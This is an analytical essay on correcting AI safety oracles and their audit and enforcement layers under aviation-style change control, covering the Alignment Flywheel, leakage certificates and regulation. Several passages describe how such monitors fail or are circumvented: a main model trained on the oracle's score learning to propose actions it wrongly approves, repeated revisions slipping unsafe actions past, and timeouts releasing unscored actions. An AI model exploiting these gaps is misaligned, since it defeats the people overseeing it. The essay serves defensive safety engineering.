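Some AI researchers want to correct safety failures the way a manufacturer patches a monitor, by changing a separate component and leaving the main model alone. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that common training methods build safety into the model's weights, so engineers cannot reuse it in another model or correct it without retraining. They propose learning a separate scoring component from examples of expert behaviour, then improving it through a cycle of attack and repair called the Alignment Flywheel.

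DO-178C does not apply to an AI safety oracle unless it runs on an aircraft, but the standard's procedure for changes is a good way to find out how much of the system a small patch leaves unaffected.

### How the Alignment Flywheel works

In the fuller version of the design, each action goes through four steps:

1. The main model proposes an action, such as a reply to a patient.
2. A safety oracle returns a safety score for the action and its uncertainty about that score.
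3. An audit layer adds a second uncertainty, which reflects how well earlier audits have covered that kind of case.
4. An enforcement layer allows the action, blocks it, asks the main model to revise it, or escalates it, which means holding it back for review.

Suppose a patient feels dizzy after starting a new medicine, and the main model drafts a reassuring reply. The oracle may give the reply a high safety score with little uncertainty. But if nobody has checked how the oracle scores replies about side effects, the audit layer reports high uncertainty, and the enforcement layer holds the reply back. The audit state records which kinds of case have been checked.

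When the oracle makes a mistake, engineers or automated agents confirm it against written rules, group it with similar mistakes and write a correction. The correction changes the oracle or the audit state but not the main model, a property the designers call patch locality.

### What a governance batch contains

Corrections go out in a governance batch, which contains:

- the corrections themselves;
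- the version the batch starts from and the version it produces;
- links to the confirmed failures that prompted it;
- the results of regression tests, which check that the patch has not broken anything that used to work;
- a signature and a time.

A batch can go live only if its signature is valid, the required test evidence is present and its starting version is on the permitted upgrade path. The release manager sends the batch to a small part of the fleet, then to more, and finally to all. If performance gets worse, the release manager records a rollback and tells the systems to return to the previous permitted version. In high-risk uses, a person has to sign each batch before release.

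Most of this resembles the FAA's conditions for loadable software, but the designers' sample batch contains much less detail. Its signature is only the words "regression-verified", its release information is blank, and its test evidence consists of three counts: 60 patches accepted, three rejected and 142 flawed points that the patches should cover. An auditor could not tell from it who approved the batch or which tests it passed.

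### The two demonstrations

The first demonstration tested an oracle without a main model. The oracle scored points in a cube by how well they matched an expert's path. It had learned to give high scores near the path, but it also gave them to many points far away. On a 20 × 20 × 20 grid, 783 of the 8,000 cells had high scores and were close enough to the path to justify them. Another 4,927 had scores too high for their distance from the path.

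Each patch lowered the scores around one point. After 12 rounds and 739 patches, no flawed cells remained, and all 783 accepted cells were still accepted.

That second result is weaker than it sounds, because a cell counted as accepted if its score stayed above 0.005. The accepted cells all started above 0.86, so a cell could lose almost its entire score and still count. The demonstration also used the same rule, a distance of 0.34 from the path, to find flaws, confirm them and count those left, so none of its tests would have shown whether 0.34 was the wrong distance.

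The second demonstration was closer to a working system. It used 15 invented patient messages, each with a draft reply and a proposed level of review. Six replies were safe, six were unsafe, and three were borderline but already marked for clinician review. The main model was a pass-through that generated nothing and passed on the prepared reply. The oracle scored each reply by its medication content, signs of urgency, the quality of the evidence and whether the proposed review was adequate.

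| | Allowed | Blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original oracle and audit state | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second batch | 9 | 6 | 0 |

By the end, the system blocked all six unsafe replies and allowed the other nine. But the designers ran the same 15 cases each time, so these results show that the patches worked on those cases but are little evidence of how the system would handle new ones. Even if the nine allowed replies had been a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

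The designers say the demonstrations show that the process can run and that its parts can be replaced, but not that it is safe in production, clinically valid or able to catch every failure. They list formal guarantees of patch safety and well-calibrated uncertainty as future work.

### Level

In aviation, the first step would be to determine what happens if the oracle fails. In the patient-message system, the oracle might pass a reply telling a patient to stop taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient could have a fatal stroke. If the hospital borrowed the rule that a monitor takes the level of the most severe failure it guards against, the oracle would be Level A.

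The audit and enforcement layers would need the same level, because an error in either could release the same reply. The audit state is an input to the enforcement layer, which has a safety-related function, so a change to the audit layer can affect safety. This is easy to overlook because the audit layer looks like record-keeping. The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003), the withdrawn order with the ten impact analyses, warned about changes to any component that provides input to one with a safety-related function.

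In the cube demonstration, a planning program wrote the patches, choosing where to put each one and how wide to make it. An equivalent aviation tool would need qualification if later tests would not catch its errors.

The main model could have a lower level than the oracle, which is much of the design's appeal. However, the aviation rule that lets a Level A monitor supervise a less rigorously developed function still requires that function to reach at least Level C. A large language model seems unlikely to reach it, since nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

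### Independence

The oracle should not fail for the same reason as the main model. Malomgré and Simoens also suggest using the learned score as a reward to guide a model's training, which could cause such a shared failure. If the score is wrong about some kind of action, a main model trained on it may learn to propose that action, and the oracle will then approve it. A hospital that wants an independent oracle should therefore keep it out of the main model's training.

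Shared inputs are another threat. In the patient-message demonstration, each case came with a label for how well the evidence supported the reply. If the main model supplied that label in a real system, one mistake could both produce a bad reply and raise that reply's safety score.

Choosing an oracle from a different developer helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two language models judging the same claims both accepted a false one. With one of the paper's methods for reading the models' internal states, pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family.

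A formula shows why the improvement is so small. If each model accepts a false claim with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

P(both accept) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving *p* with the correlation still at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%. At least in this range, a more accurate oracle therefore reduces shared errors more than a less correlated one does. Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging fixed claims and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

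### Impact analysis

The Flywheel's software has five types of correction, and they can affect decisions in different ways.

| Correction | What it changes | Likely effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial patch | Lowers scores around a point | More blocked |
| Blocked phrase | Sets the score to zero for any reply containing the phrase | More blocked |
| Review requirement | Gives a low score to replies that lack a required level of review | More blocked |
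| Audit update | Marks a kind of case as checked | More allowed |
| Rule update | Changes the rules for confirming failures | Either, through later corrections |

(Neither demonstration used a rule update.)

For the first three corrections, the main risk is a false block, the equivalent of the autopilot monitor disconnecting a healthy autopilot. Blocking more is not always safer. If a patient describes chest pain and the draft reply contains a blocked phrase, the system might have escalated the message to a person before the correction. After the correction, it blocks the reply, and someone has to make sure the patient still gets an answer.

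The analysis should also include the clinicians who review escalated replies. The FAA's old order listed increased pilot workload as a possible safety effect, and a patch that causes more escalations similarly increases the clinicians' workload. If they can review 100 replies a day and escalations rise from 80 to 120 a day, the backlog grows by 20 a day.

### Why an audit update needs the same care as a code change

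An audit update may look like paperwork, since it changes neither the main model nor the oracle's scores. But it is a change to safety-relevant data, because it can release replies that the system used to hold back. The enforcement layer in the patient-message demonstration applied these rules in order:

1. If the oracle's own uncertainty is too high, escalate.
2. If the safety score is below 0.4, block.
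3. If the evidence is weak, the score is below 0.85 and the audit uncertainty is at least 0.6, escalate.
4. Otherwise, allow.

The audit layer gave each kind of case an uncertainty of 0.85 if unchecked and 0.15 if checked. Marking a kind as checked therefore turned off the third rule for every case of that kind. Any reply with weak evidence and a score between 0.4 and 0.85 could then go out, provided the oracle's own uncertainty was low enough.

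Suppose the third rule holds back 1,000 replies a month for clinicians to review. Ten are unsafe, and the clinicians catch nine, so one gets through. If an audit update releases all 1,000 without review, all ten get through, even though the main model and the oracle have not changed.

The release was probably harmless in the demonstration because the three borderline replies were already going to a clinician. But the audit state classified cases only by type, quality of evidence and urgency. It did not record whether a clinician would see the reply, so something outside the audit state had to ensure that one did.

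There was also little evidence for marking a case as checked. In one example, an automated attacker found a reply suggesting that a patient could stop taking warfarin and switch to another drug. The resulting batch blocked the phrase "stop taking", required a clinician's review for medication questions with weak evidence, and marked routine medication questions with conflicting evidence as checked. But engineers who find one failure should normally look for more. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such replies is unsafe, they would need about 3,000 randomly chosen cases without a failure.

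The cube demonstration had a similar problem. Its sample batch patched a single point and marked a class of cases as checked, but identified the class only by its distance of 0.7 from the expert's path. Taken literally, that class includes points on every side of the path, most of them far from the patch.

A better audit state would record how many cases the reviewers checked, how they chose those cases, and which versions of the oracle and main model they used. If either version changed, including through a rollback, someone would have to decide whether the record was still valid. If the release manager restores an old oracle but keeps the new audit state, the system releases cases that reviewers approved with a different oracle.

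### Containment

Showing that a patch affects only the failures it was meant to correct is much harder than showing that the main model's file has not changed, which requires only a byte-for-byte comparison with the approved version.

Each patch in the cube demonstration lowered scores according to a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. If *d* is the distance from the centre of the patch and *β* is its bandwidth, which sets its width, the reduction is:

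reduction = exp(−*d*² / 2*β*²)

At the centre, the reduction is 1, enough to bring any score down to zero. At two bandwidths (*d* = 2*β*), it is exp(−2), or about 13.5% of its peak, and at three bandwidths it is 1.1%. The reduction never reaches zero, so a Gaussian patch is concentrated around a point but not strictly local.

One patch at that distance would lower a score of 0.9 to about 0.76, which may not matter. But the effects of separate patches add up. Five patches, each two bandwidths away, would lower the score to 0.22. If the enforcement layer blocked anything below 0.4, as in the patient-message demonstration, it would block an acceptable action after all five patches that it would have allowed after any one of them.

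To guard against this, the planning program narrowed or rejected patches when a batch would have lowered any accepted cell's score by more than 0.10. But the limit applied to each batch separately, so over 12 batches it would in principle have allowed a total reduction of 1.2, more than the highest possible score.

A patch can also be too narrow. The grid points were about 0.105 apart, and the planner could use a bandwidth as small as 0.03. A patch that narrow lowers the score by only 0.21 halfway to the next grid point. A flawed score of 0.9 would still be about 0.69 there unless another patch overlapped. Checking the grid would reveal no flaw, because every grid point had a score of zero.

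Patches to text have the same problem. After the batch that blocked "stop taking", the oracle would give a score of zero to the good advice "Do not stop taking warfarin without asking your doctor" because it contains that phrase.

Patches can also slow the oracle down. The cube oracle adds up the effects of all its patches whenever it scores a point, so it has more to calculate as patches accumulate. If an oracle takes too long, the enforcement layer times out. It then blocks high-risk actions but may allow lower-risk ones and log them for later review. A patch that slows the oracle could therefore let a lower-risk action through without a safety score, so engineers need to measure the worst-case response time after every batch.

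### Renewed verification

The engineers have to test the changed parts of the oracle or audit state, and then every decision the change could affect. For a Gaussian patch, that means testing points at several distances from the centre and between the grid points. They should also compare the accepted cells' scores before and after the patch, not just check that each is above 0.005. For a blocked phrase, they need to test both safe and unsafe replies that contain it.

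They also need cases that played no part in writing the patch. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a safety filter for AI agents whose developers keep separate pools of examples for proposing changes and for testing them. Near-duplicates and variants of the same attack must stay in one pool, so that a patch cannot pass its test just because the test case is almost a copy of the case that prompted it. Whoever proposes a change cannot alter the labels, approve the change or deploy it. This separation of roles is stricter than the Flywheel's low-risk mode, which can automate both verification and correction. It resembles DO-178C's requirement that people outside the development team do some of the checks.

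How much old evidence engineers can keep depends on how they make the correction. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that is retrained from its base model in every round. If the new version does worse on an earlier scenario, further training has to fix the regression before release. In avionics terms, the whole guardrail is changed software, so every old test has to be rerun. Blocking a phrase, by contrast, leaves the rest of the oracle's code unchanged, so engineers have a better case for keeping old results on replies that do not contain the phrase.

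Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that deep neural networks are hard to edit locally, because an update can make them forget other things they have learned. Adding patches on top of the network avoids this, but then the tests have to cover the network and all its patches together.

### Classification

Most of these corrections would be major changes under the European and British rule for Level A software. An audit update changes one entry in a data set, much like a parameter data item, so it may seem to qualify for the UK CAA's exception for parameters that stay within a verified range.

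The system holds back replies to a kind of case because nobody has checked it well enough, so releasing them would usually fall outside the verified range. A hospital might be an exception if it tested the system with those replies released, had the results approved, and kept the restriction for some other reason. The FAA lists configuration data among the items for impact analysis, "especially when activating or deactivating functions", and releasing a new kind of reply comes close to activating a function.

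Adding a blocked phrase is more likely to qualify as a minor change, but only if the engineers have shown that false blocks are harmless. On a strict reading, the change would still be major if the phrase is in the oracle's Level A code.

### When the main model can stay as it is

The main model does not need retraining if the oracle can prevent the failure by itself and the system still works acceptably when the oracle blocks or escalates the action. The model needs testing with the new oracle if the patch can change what the model receives or does next, or let new kinds of output reach the user.

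| Situation | What the main model needs |
|---|---|
| The patch only blocks more, the model never learns of the block, and a safe fallback exists | No new run, but engineers replay its recorded outputs through the new oracle |
| An audit update releases a kind of case | Tests in which the model generates many new cases of that kind |
| The model revises blocked actions or works in several steps | Live tests with the new oracle |
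| The hospital replaces the main model | All the combined tests again, and a review of the audit state |
| The new oracle blocks too much useful output | Retraining or replacement, followed by the combined tests |

Recorded model outputs are enough to compare the old and patched oracles only if the oracle's responses don't go back to the model, because the model would then have produced the same outputs with either version. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a guardrail that explains the problem with a plan to the agent so that it can write a safer one. If a patch changes that explanation, the main model gets different input and may write a different plan.

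Revision also gives the model more chances to get an unsafe action through. If the oracle misses 5% of unsafe proposals and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of five unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The Flywheel limits this risk by sending a case for audit after too many rounds of revision, but only a live test can measure how often the model reaches that limit.

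Some theory supports leaving the main model alone. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can learn its task without considering the safety filter and, in the long run, perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. But the agent keeps the filter it trained with, so the proof does not cover a filter patched later. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) adds that an agent trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. An audit update that removes a restriction could expose this dependence.

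Test results with one main model may not hold for another. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) took a safety layer developed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested it unchanged on GPT-5.3-Codex. The second model complied with 1.3% of harmful requests without the layer and 10.7% with it. The test was small, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The layer also added text to the model's instructions, which a purely external oracle would not do. Even so, a hospital that replaced its main model but kept its oracle would be unwise to rely on the old test results.

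The main model needs retraining when the oracle can keep the system safe only by blocking so many replies that the system is of little use. If a patched oracle correctly blocks 60% of the main model's replies about medication, clinicians have to write most of those replies themselves, and the hospital needs a better main model.

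## Whether learned components can be changed within declared limits

A blocked phrase or a Gaussian patch is added on top of an oracle without changing the rest of it. But if engineers correct a neural network oracle by training it further, billions of weights can change at once, and no part of the oracle is clearly unaffected. Comparing files byte for byte can confirm that an unpatched autopilot is unchanged, but it doesn't help with a retrained oracle, whose file is supposed to differ.

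Engineers could instead declare in advance which decisions an update may change, then check that it leaves the others alone. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) presents a method for doing this and tests whether ordinary training updates would pass. The tests used general language models, mostly answering multiple-choice questions, rather than safety oracles. The results show how training updates tend to spread to other decisions, but a real oracle could do better or worse.

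### Declaring the scope before training

Suppose a hospital wants to retrain its oracle to be stricter about medication. The procedure would go like this:

1. The developer writes down the scope of the update, in this case all messages about medication, and publishes a hash of it. (A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so a later edit to the text would give a different code.)
2. The developer trains the new version.
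3. The hospital runs both versions on the same messages and counts the decisions that differ outside the scope.
4. If the count shows with enough confidence that the rate is below a tolerance, such as 5%, the hospital certifies the update.

Usama and Qadir call the rate in the third step "leakage". If 2,000 of 10,000 messages are about medication, and the update changes 400 decisions on those and 600 on the other 8,000, the leakage is 600 out of 8,000, or 7.5%. Only 400 of the 1,000 changed decisions, or 40%, are inside the scope.

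The hash prevents the developer from seeing what changed and then defining the scope to match. A scope that covered every message would have no leakage, so the developer also has to report how much of the traffic the scope covers.

The test only compares two versions, so it doesn't require known correct answers. This makes it easy to run, but an improvement outside the scope still counts as leakage.

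The usual checks on updates measure something else. If *m* is the share of traffic inside the scope, then:

total rate of change = *m* × (rate inside the scope) + (1 − *m*) × leakage

One of the updates had a scope of 8.9% of the traffic and changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so a test that allowed a total change of 2% would have rejected the update even if it had changed nothing outside its scope. A test based on accuracy can make the opposite error and miss changes outside the scope. A medical update switched 7.7% of one model's answers outside the scope between right and wrong, but accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points.

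### How far ordinary updates spread

Usama and Qadir collected 34,136 questions from eleven domains. Their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have about 7 and 8 billion parameters, and they repeated some tests on a third model family and on models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained four kinds of update:

- The medical update used 2,000 medical exam questions.
- The legal update used 2,000 questions about court cases.
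- The policy update taught the model to file science and technology news under business.
- The edit update replaced 400 facts with false ones.

The table shows the results with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights as they are.

| Update | Leakage, Qwen | Leakage, Llama | Changes inside scope, Qwen | Changes inside scope, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 15.9% | 33.5% | 25.2% |
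| Legal | 9.5% | 15.6% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
| Policy | 21.8% | 30.5% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| Edit | 98.1% | 81.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

Across all runs of the medical, legal and policy updates, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope. Little of the change is noise, because rerunning the old model with the questions grouped into different batches changed fewer than 1% of its decisions.

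The edit update did worst because every training example taught the model to reject the answer it would otherwise have given, and it learned to do that everywhere. The policy update went wrong in a similar way, because business was always option C in the training articles and more than 80% of the leaked decisions moved to C. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. A hospital could easily make the same mistake if, for example, all the unsafe replies in its training data were longer than the safe ones.

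A description of the scope poorly predicted where an update would leak, and sometimes did worse than chance. For the medical and legal updates, the old model's confidence in a decision was a much better predictor. Those updates changed 50–60% of its near-ties but fewer than 1% of its most confident answers. A low-compute trial run of the training also predicted the leaks well in most cases. But to hold leakage to 5% by declaring the affected questions in advance, the developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic.

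Most of the other training methods, including full fine-tuning (which adjusts every weight) and learning from preferences, also noticeably changed the model's behaviour outside the scope. The exception was reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers, when the model could already solve most of them. This changed only 0.8–2.0% of the multiple-choice decisions outside the scope, perhaps because the model had little left to learn.

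### Anchoring the new model to the old one

Leakage closely followed one quantity, which was how far an update shifted the model's answer probabilities on questions outside the scope. Across 256 trained versions, the rank correlation was 0.94. So the obvious remedy is to penalise that shift during training, which Usama and Qadir call anchoring:

training loss = loss on the new task + *β* × average divergence from the old model

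The divergence compares the two models' answer probabilities on ordinary questions collected before the update, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. These questions don't need to come with correct answers either.

With *β* at 1, leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 3.3% on Qwen and from 15.9% to 5.2% on Llama. Leakage from the policy update fell to 1.6% on Qwen and 2.7% on Llama, and the model still refiled the news as intended. The more familiar remedies did worse. For example, shrinking the policy update to a quarter of its size left leakage at 4.4% or more on both models and roughly halved the intended effect.

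None of the ordinary LoRA updates could be certified for 5% leakage. Anchored versions of the medical, legal and policy updates all were, on both main models, after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions. The operator can check results as they arrive and stop once there is enough evidence. This requires a confidence bound that stays valid under repeated checking, because an ordinary bound, checked often enough, will eventually pass an update by chance. In a simulation with leakage of exactly 2%, recalculating an ordinary 95% bound every five questions wrongly certified 33% of updates.

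The results held up fairly well on questions that Usama and Qadir had set aside until the end. Of 13 anchored updates that used other training methods or model sizes, 12 earned the 5% certificate again. In three of those 12, Usama and Qadir could no longer detect the intended improvement, so these updates may have achieved nothing within the scope, even though they changed little outside it.

Anchoring has other limits:

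- It cost Qwen part of an already small gain in medical accuracy.
- It needs sample questions in the same format as the real traffic. General chat text hardly helped.
- It did not work everywhere. No version of the third model, Mistral-7B, earned the certificate reliably, and neither did the edit update on Llama.
- Leakage can add up over successive updates. After four anchored updates, 4.3% of Qwen's decisions outside all the declared scopes had changed, compared with 19% after four ordinary ones. If each update has a 5% certificate, the guaranteed total reaches 100% after 20 updates and is then worthless.

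The per-batch limit in the cube demonstration had the same weakness. A hospital that updates its oracle monthly would need to compare each new version with both the original and the previous one.

### What a 5% certificate would mean for an oracle

An oracle that allows, blocks or escalates a reply chooses from a short list, so its task is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to holding a conversation. That is encouraging, because the certificates did not work for conversation. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models on 2,000 chat prompts with a different batch size, 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's changed in substance. Tiny rounding differences can alter one word early in a response, which then changes the rest. Because the old models already varied this much, no update could be certified within a limit of 5% or even 10%. This method therefore could not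 certify changes to the main model in the hospital's system, which writes open-ended replies.

For the oracle, the bigger problem is that leakage counts every changed decision equally. Suppose the hospital's oracle checks 100,000 replies a month outside the declared scope and blocks the 500 that are unsafe. If an update releases all 500 and changes nothing else, the leakage is 0.5%, and the update will easily qualify for a 5% certificate.

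Something like this happened in the experiments, where one anchored version of the edit update on Qwen had leakage of only 5.3% overall but changed about nine in ten answers to questions about facts closely related to the edited ones. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring and certifying important groups of cases separately. For an oracle, the most important group is surely the replies that the old version blocked.

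The closest test to a safety judgement used 720 unsafe prompts. The medical update changed whether the model refused in 1.4–2.1% of cases, compared with 0.3–1.0% for a rerun of the old model. Anchoring made no measurable difference. The numbers are small and come from one type of update, but they give no reason to expect that anchoring on ordinary questions will protect refusals.

### A verified range for a model's weights

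Each new version is tested after anchoring. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead try to prove in advance that a whole range of possible weights is acceptable. The idea is very similar to the verified range for the autopilot monitor's delay.

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0.9, and engineers prove that its error rate on its existing task is at most 5% for any weight from 0.7 to 1.2. If later training would move the weight to 1.4, they set it to 1.2, the nearest value in the range. The proof still applies, whatever data or training method was used.

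A real network needs an interval for every weight. To check a set of intervals, the method passes them through the network layer by layer and calculates the worst output they could produce for each test input. This takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. An optimiser then widens the intervals as far as it can without exceeding the error limit, because wider intervals leave more room for later training.

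The limit concerns average error on future cases, and the engineers only have a sample. They therefore have to leave a margin:

worst error on the sample ≤ limit − √(ln(1/*b*) / 2*N*)

Here *N* is the number of test cases and *b* is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 cases and *b* at 5%, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the engineers have to show that no permitted set of weights gets more than 3.8% of the sample wrong.

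Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this on small image-recognition networks and on language tasks such as detecting hate speech. Performance on the new tasks was generally close to that of methods with no guarantee, but the guaranteed minimum on the old task was sometimes well below the model's actual performance. Knowing what the next update would involve helped a great deal. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% when the method chose the intervals without examples from that task and 73% when it used a few.

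The calculated worst case gets more pessimistic as a network gets deeper or wider, until the early layers can barely change. This is probably why the larger tests kept most of the network fixed. In the language tests, only a single final layer was trained, on top of large commercial and open models that were left unchanged. A hospital that built an oracle the same way would at least know which weights an update could change.

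The guarantee covers only average performance on the old task. A model could replace its errors with a completely different set of the same size and stay within the limit. Nor does the guarantee ensure any improvement on the new task, since an update that does nothing would satisfy the definition of safety. So this method can protect what the oracle already does well, but engineers still have to test whether the correction worked.

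### How many cases the evidence needs

A 5% tolerance is very loose by aviation standards. The monitor in the earlier autopilot example had to miss no more than five runaways in a million, and 5% is 10,000 times that rate. Leakage is not the same as a miss, but the comparison gives an idea of how far apart the two kinds of evidence are.

The number of cases needed to close that distance follows from a short calculation. If a failure has probability *ε* in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this has to be 5% or less, which gives:

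*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *ε*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About an hour and a half |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 82 years |

These numbers are minimums. A single failure raises the first from 59 to 93. An operator who wants to watch the results and stop early also needs more cases. For a 2% limit, Usama and Qadir's two methods need 172 and 451 cases instead of 149. The margin in Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' formula is so conservative at low rates that a limit of one in ten million would take about 150 trillion cases, even if no permitted set of weights made an error on any of them.

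Leakage is also easier to measure than failures, because a computer only has to compare two decisions in each case. To count failures, a clinician may have to read each reply and decide whether it was safe, which is impractical for 30 million cases.

Testing more cases would not be enough for language models. Just rerunning the models in Usama and Qadir's study changed 0.4–1.2% of their multiple-choice decisions, so nobody could certify leakage of 0.1% until the same question got the same answer every time. Engineers normally take this repeatability for granted in an autopilot monitor.

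The guide rate for a hazardous failure is one in ten million per flight hour, and a failure rate per decision should not be read as a rate per hour. A monitor that runs 600 times a second makes 2.16 million checks an hour. If each check had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing, the monitor would fail about once every five hours. The real figure would be different because checks so close together are far from independent.

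Manufacturers of conventional avionics don't demonstrate these rates by testing either, but a retrained network offers much less of the other evidence, such as code traced to requirements. Engineers therefore have to rely more on tests, which cannot provide enough evidence at Level A or B.

### Rules that accept changes declared in advance

Regulators outside aviation already accept some changes before developers make them. Usama and Qadir cite two such rules, one American and one European.

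The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their effects and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker does not need a new submission to release a change that follows it. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for this in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

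If the FDA regulated the hospital's oracle as a device, the plan might allow the maker to retrain it every three months on new medication cases, provided that it still blocked at least 99% of a fixed set of unsafe replies and leakage stayed below 2%. A version that also judged replies about surgery would be outside the plan, and the maker would have to follow the ordinary rules for modified devices. The plan could also cover the audit state, for example by requiring 3,000 randomly chosen cases with no unsafe reply before anyone marks a kind of case as checked.

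This resembles the verified-range exception for software parameters, but the approval comes earlier. The FDA approves the tests and the pass marks, and may do so years before the new version exists. The approach therefore depends heavily on whether the tests in the plan would catch a bad version.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in service, a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification, which also covers systems that do not learn in service, excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in that assessment, so a planned correction that engineers train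 offline could also be exempt.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its obligations apply in stages. The requirements for many high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and the European Commission proposed postponing them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 16 June, concerns amendments to both the Act and the EU's main aviation safety regulation. A provider that wants to use the exemption should work from the amended text.

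Usama and Qadir point out that both rules depend on evidence that an update changed only what the developer declared. They knew of no earlier method for producing such evidence for language models, and in their experiments the standard training recipes usually failed the test. A plan such as "we will retrain the model on medication cases" describes what the developer intends, which is a poor predictor of what will change.

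### Aviation rules for learned software

An aircraft manufacturer cannot simply rely on the exemption for predetermined changes in Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act. The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through an article that amends the EU's aviation safety regulation, and EASA then writes the detailed rules. EASA's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III. The exemption is in Section 5 of that chapter, so it does not automatically become part of the aviation rules.

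EASA's first proposal is a general framework. A second was due in 2026 to bring the framework into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving towards such requirements.

EASA has also been developing technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human may be absent. Consultation on the proposal closed in August.

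In a September summary of its approach for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) included configuration control, monitoring in service and change management among the things an authority should look at. It set out no separate approval route for a retrained model, but it did say that the behaviour of a learned model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. If engineers correct the labels in a training set and retrain the model, the impact analysis therefore has to start with the data, even if they don't change the program.

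Until new rules apply, a manufacturer that retrains an approved component has to use the ordinary process for design changes. DO-178C lets engineers verify a parameter data item separately only if they can verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. Nobody can do that for a large network, so the manufacturer cannot store the network's weights in such a file and treat retraining as only a change of data. The intervals that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate come closest to a verified range, but they guarantee only an average, not the outcome of any particular runaway.

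The industry's own standard is not ready either. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance for aviation systems that use machine learning. The standard will be called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Slides from that August by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. After publication, the authorities would still have to recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

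The FAA's roadmap for AI safety, published in 2024, distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. A component that engineers retrain on the ground and then freeze is learned AI, and each new version would presumably go through the usual approval for a changed design. The roadmap is a plan, not a means of compliance, so the applicant has to agree with the FAA on what evidence would be enough.

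The table compares what happens after approval when the learned model changes with what happens when only its conventional monitor changes.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Learned model changes | Conventional monitor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | In use | No new submission if the change follows the authorised plan | Same |
| EU AI Act | In force, with staged obligations and amendments | No new assessment if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it | No new assessment if the provider planned it or it is not substantial |
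| EASA | Proposals and guidance | Ordinary design-change approval, with evidence agreed for the project | DO-178C and ordinary design-change approval |
| FAA | Roadmap | Ordinary design-change approval, with evidence agreed for the project | DO-178C and ordinary design-change approval |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | No recognised route yet | DO-178C still applies |

In aviation, a manufacturer with a learned function and a conventional monitor has a well-understood route for patching the monitor and a much less certain one for retraining the function. That is a good practical reason to correct the monitor first, if that can solve the problem.

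Sometimes the model has to change while the components around it stay the same, and it would help if engineers could recheck those components with little work. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* with small programs that help an AI model find the right button on a screen by choosing where to zoom in. After switching to a larger model, they showed it the zoomed images that the old model had chosen, which took less work than running each program again from the start.

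In three of four settings, keeping the programs chosen for the old model worked as well as the best possible choice. But no program detectably switched between helpful and harmful when the model changed, so the experiment could not show whether the lightweight check would detect a component that the new model had made unsafe.
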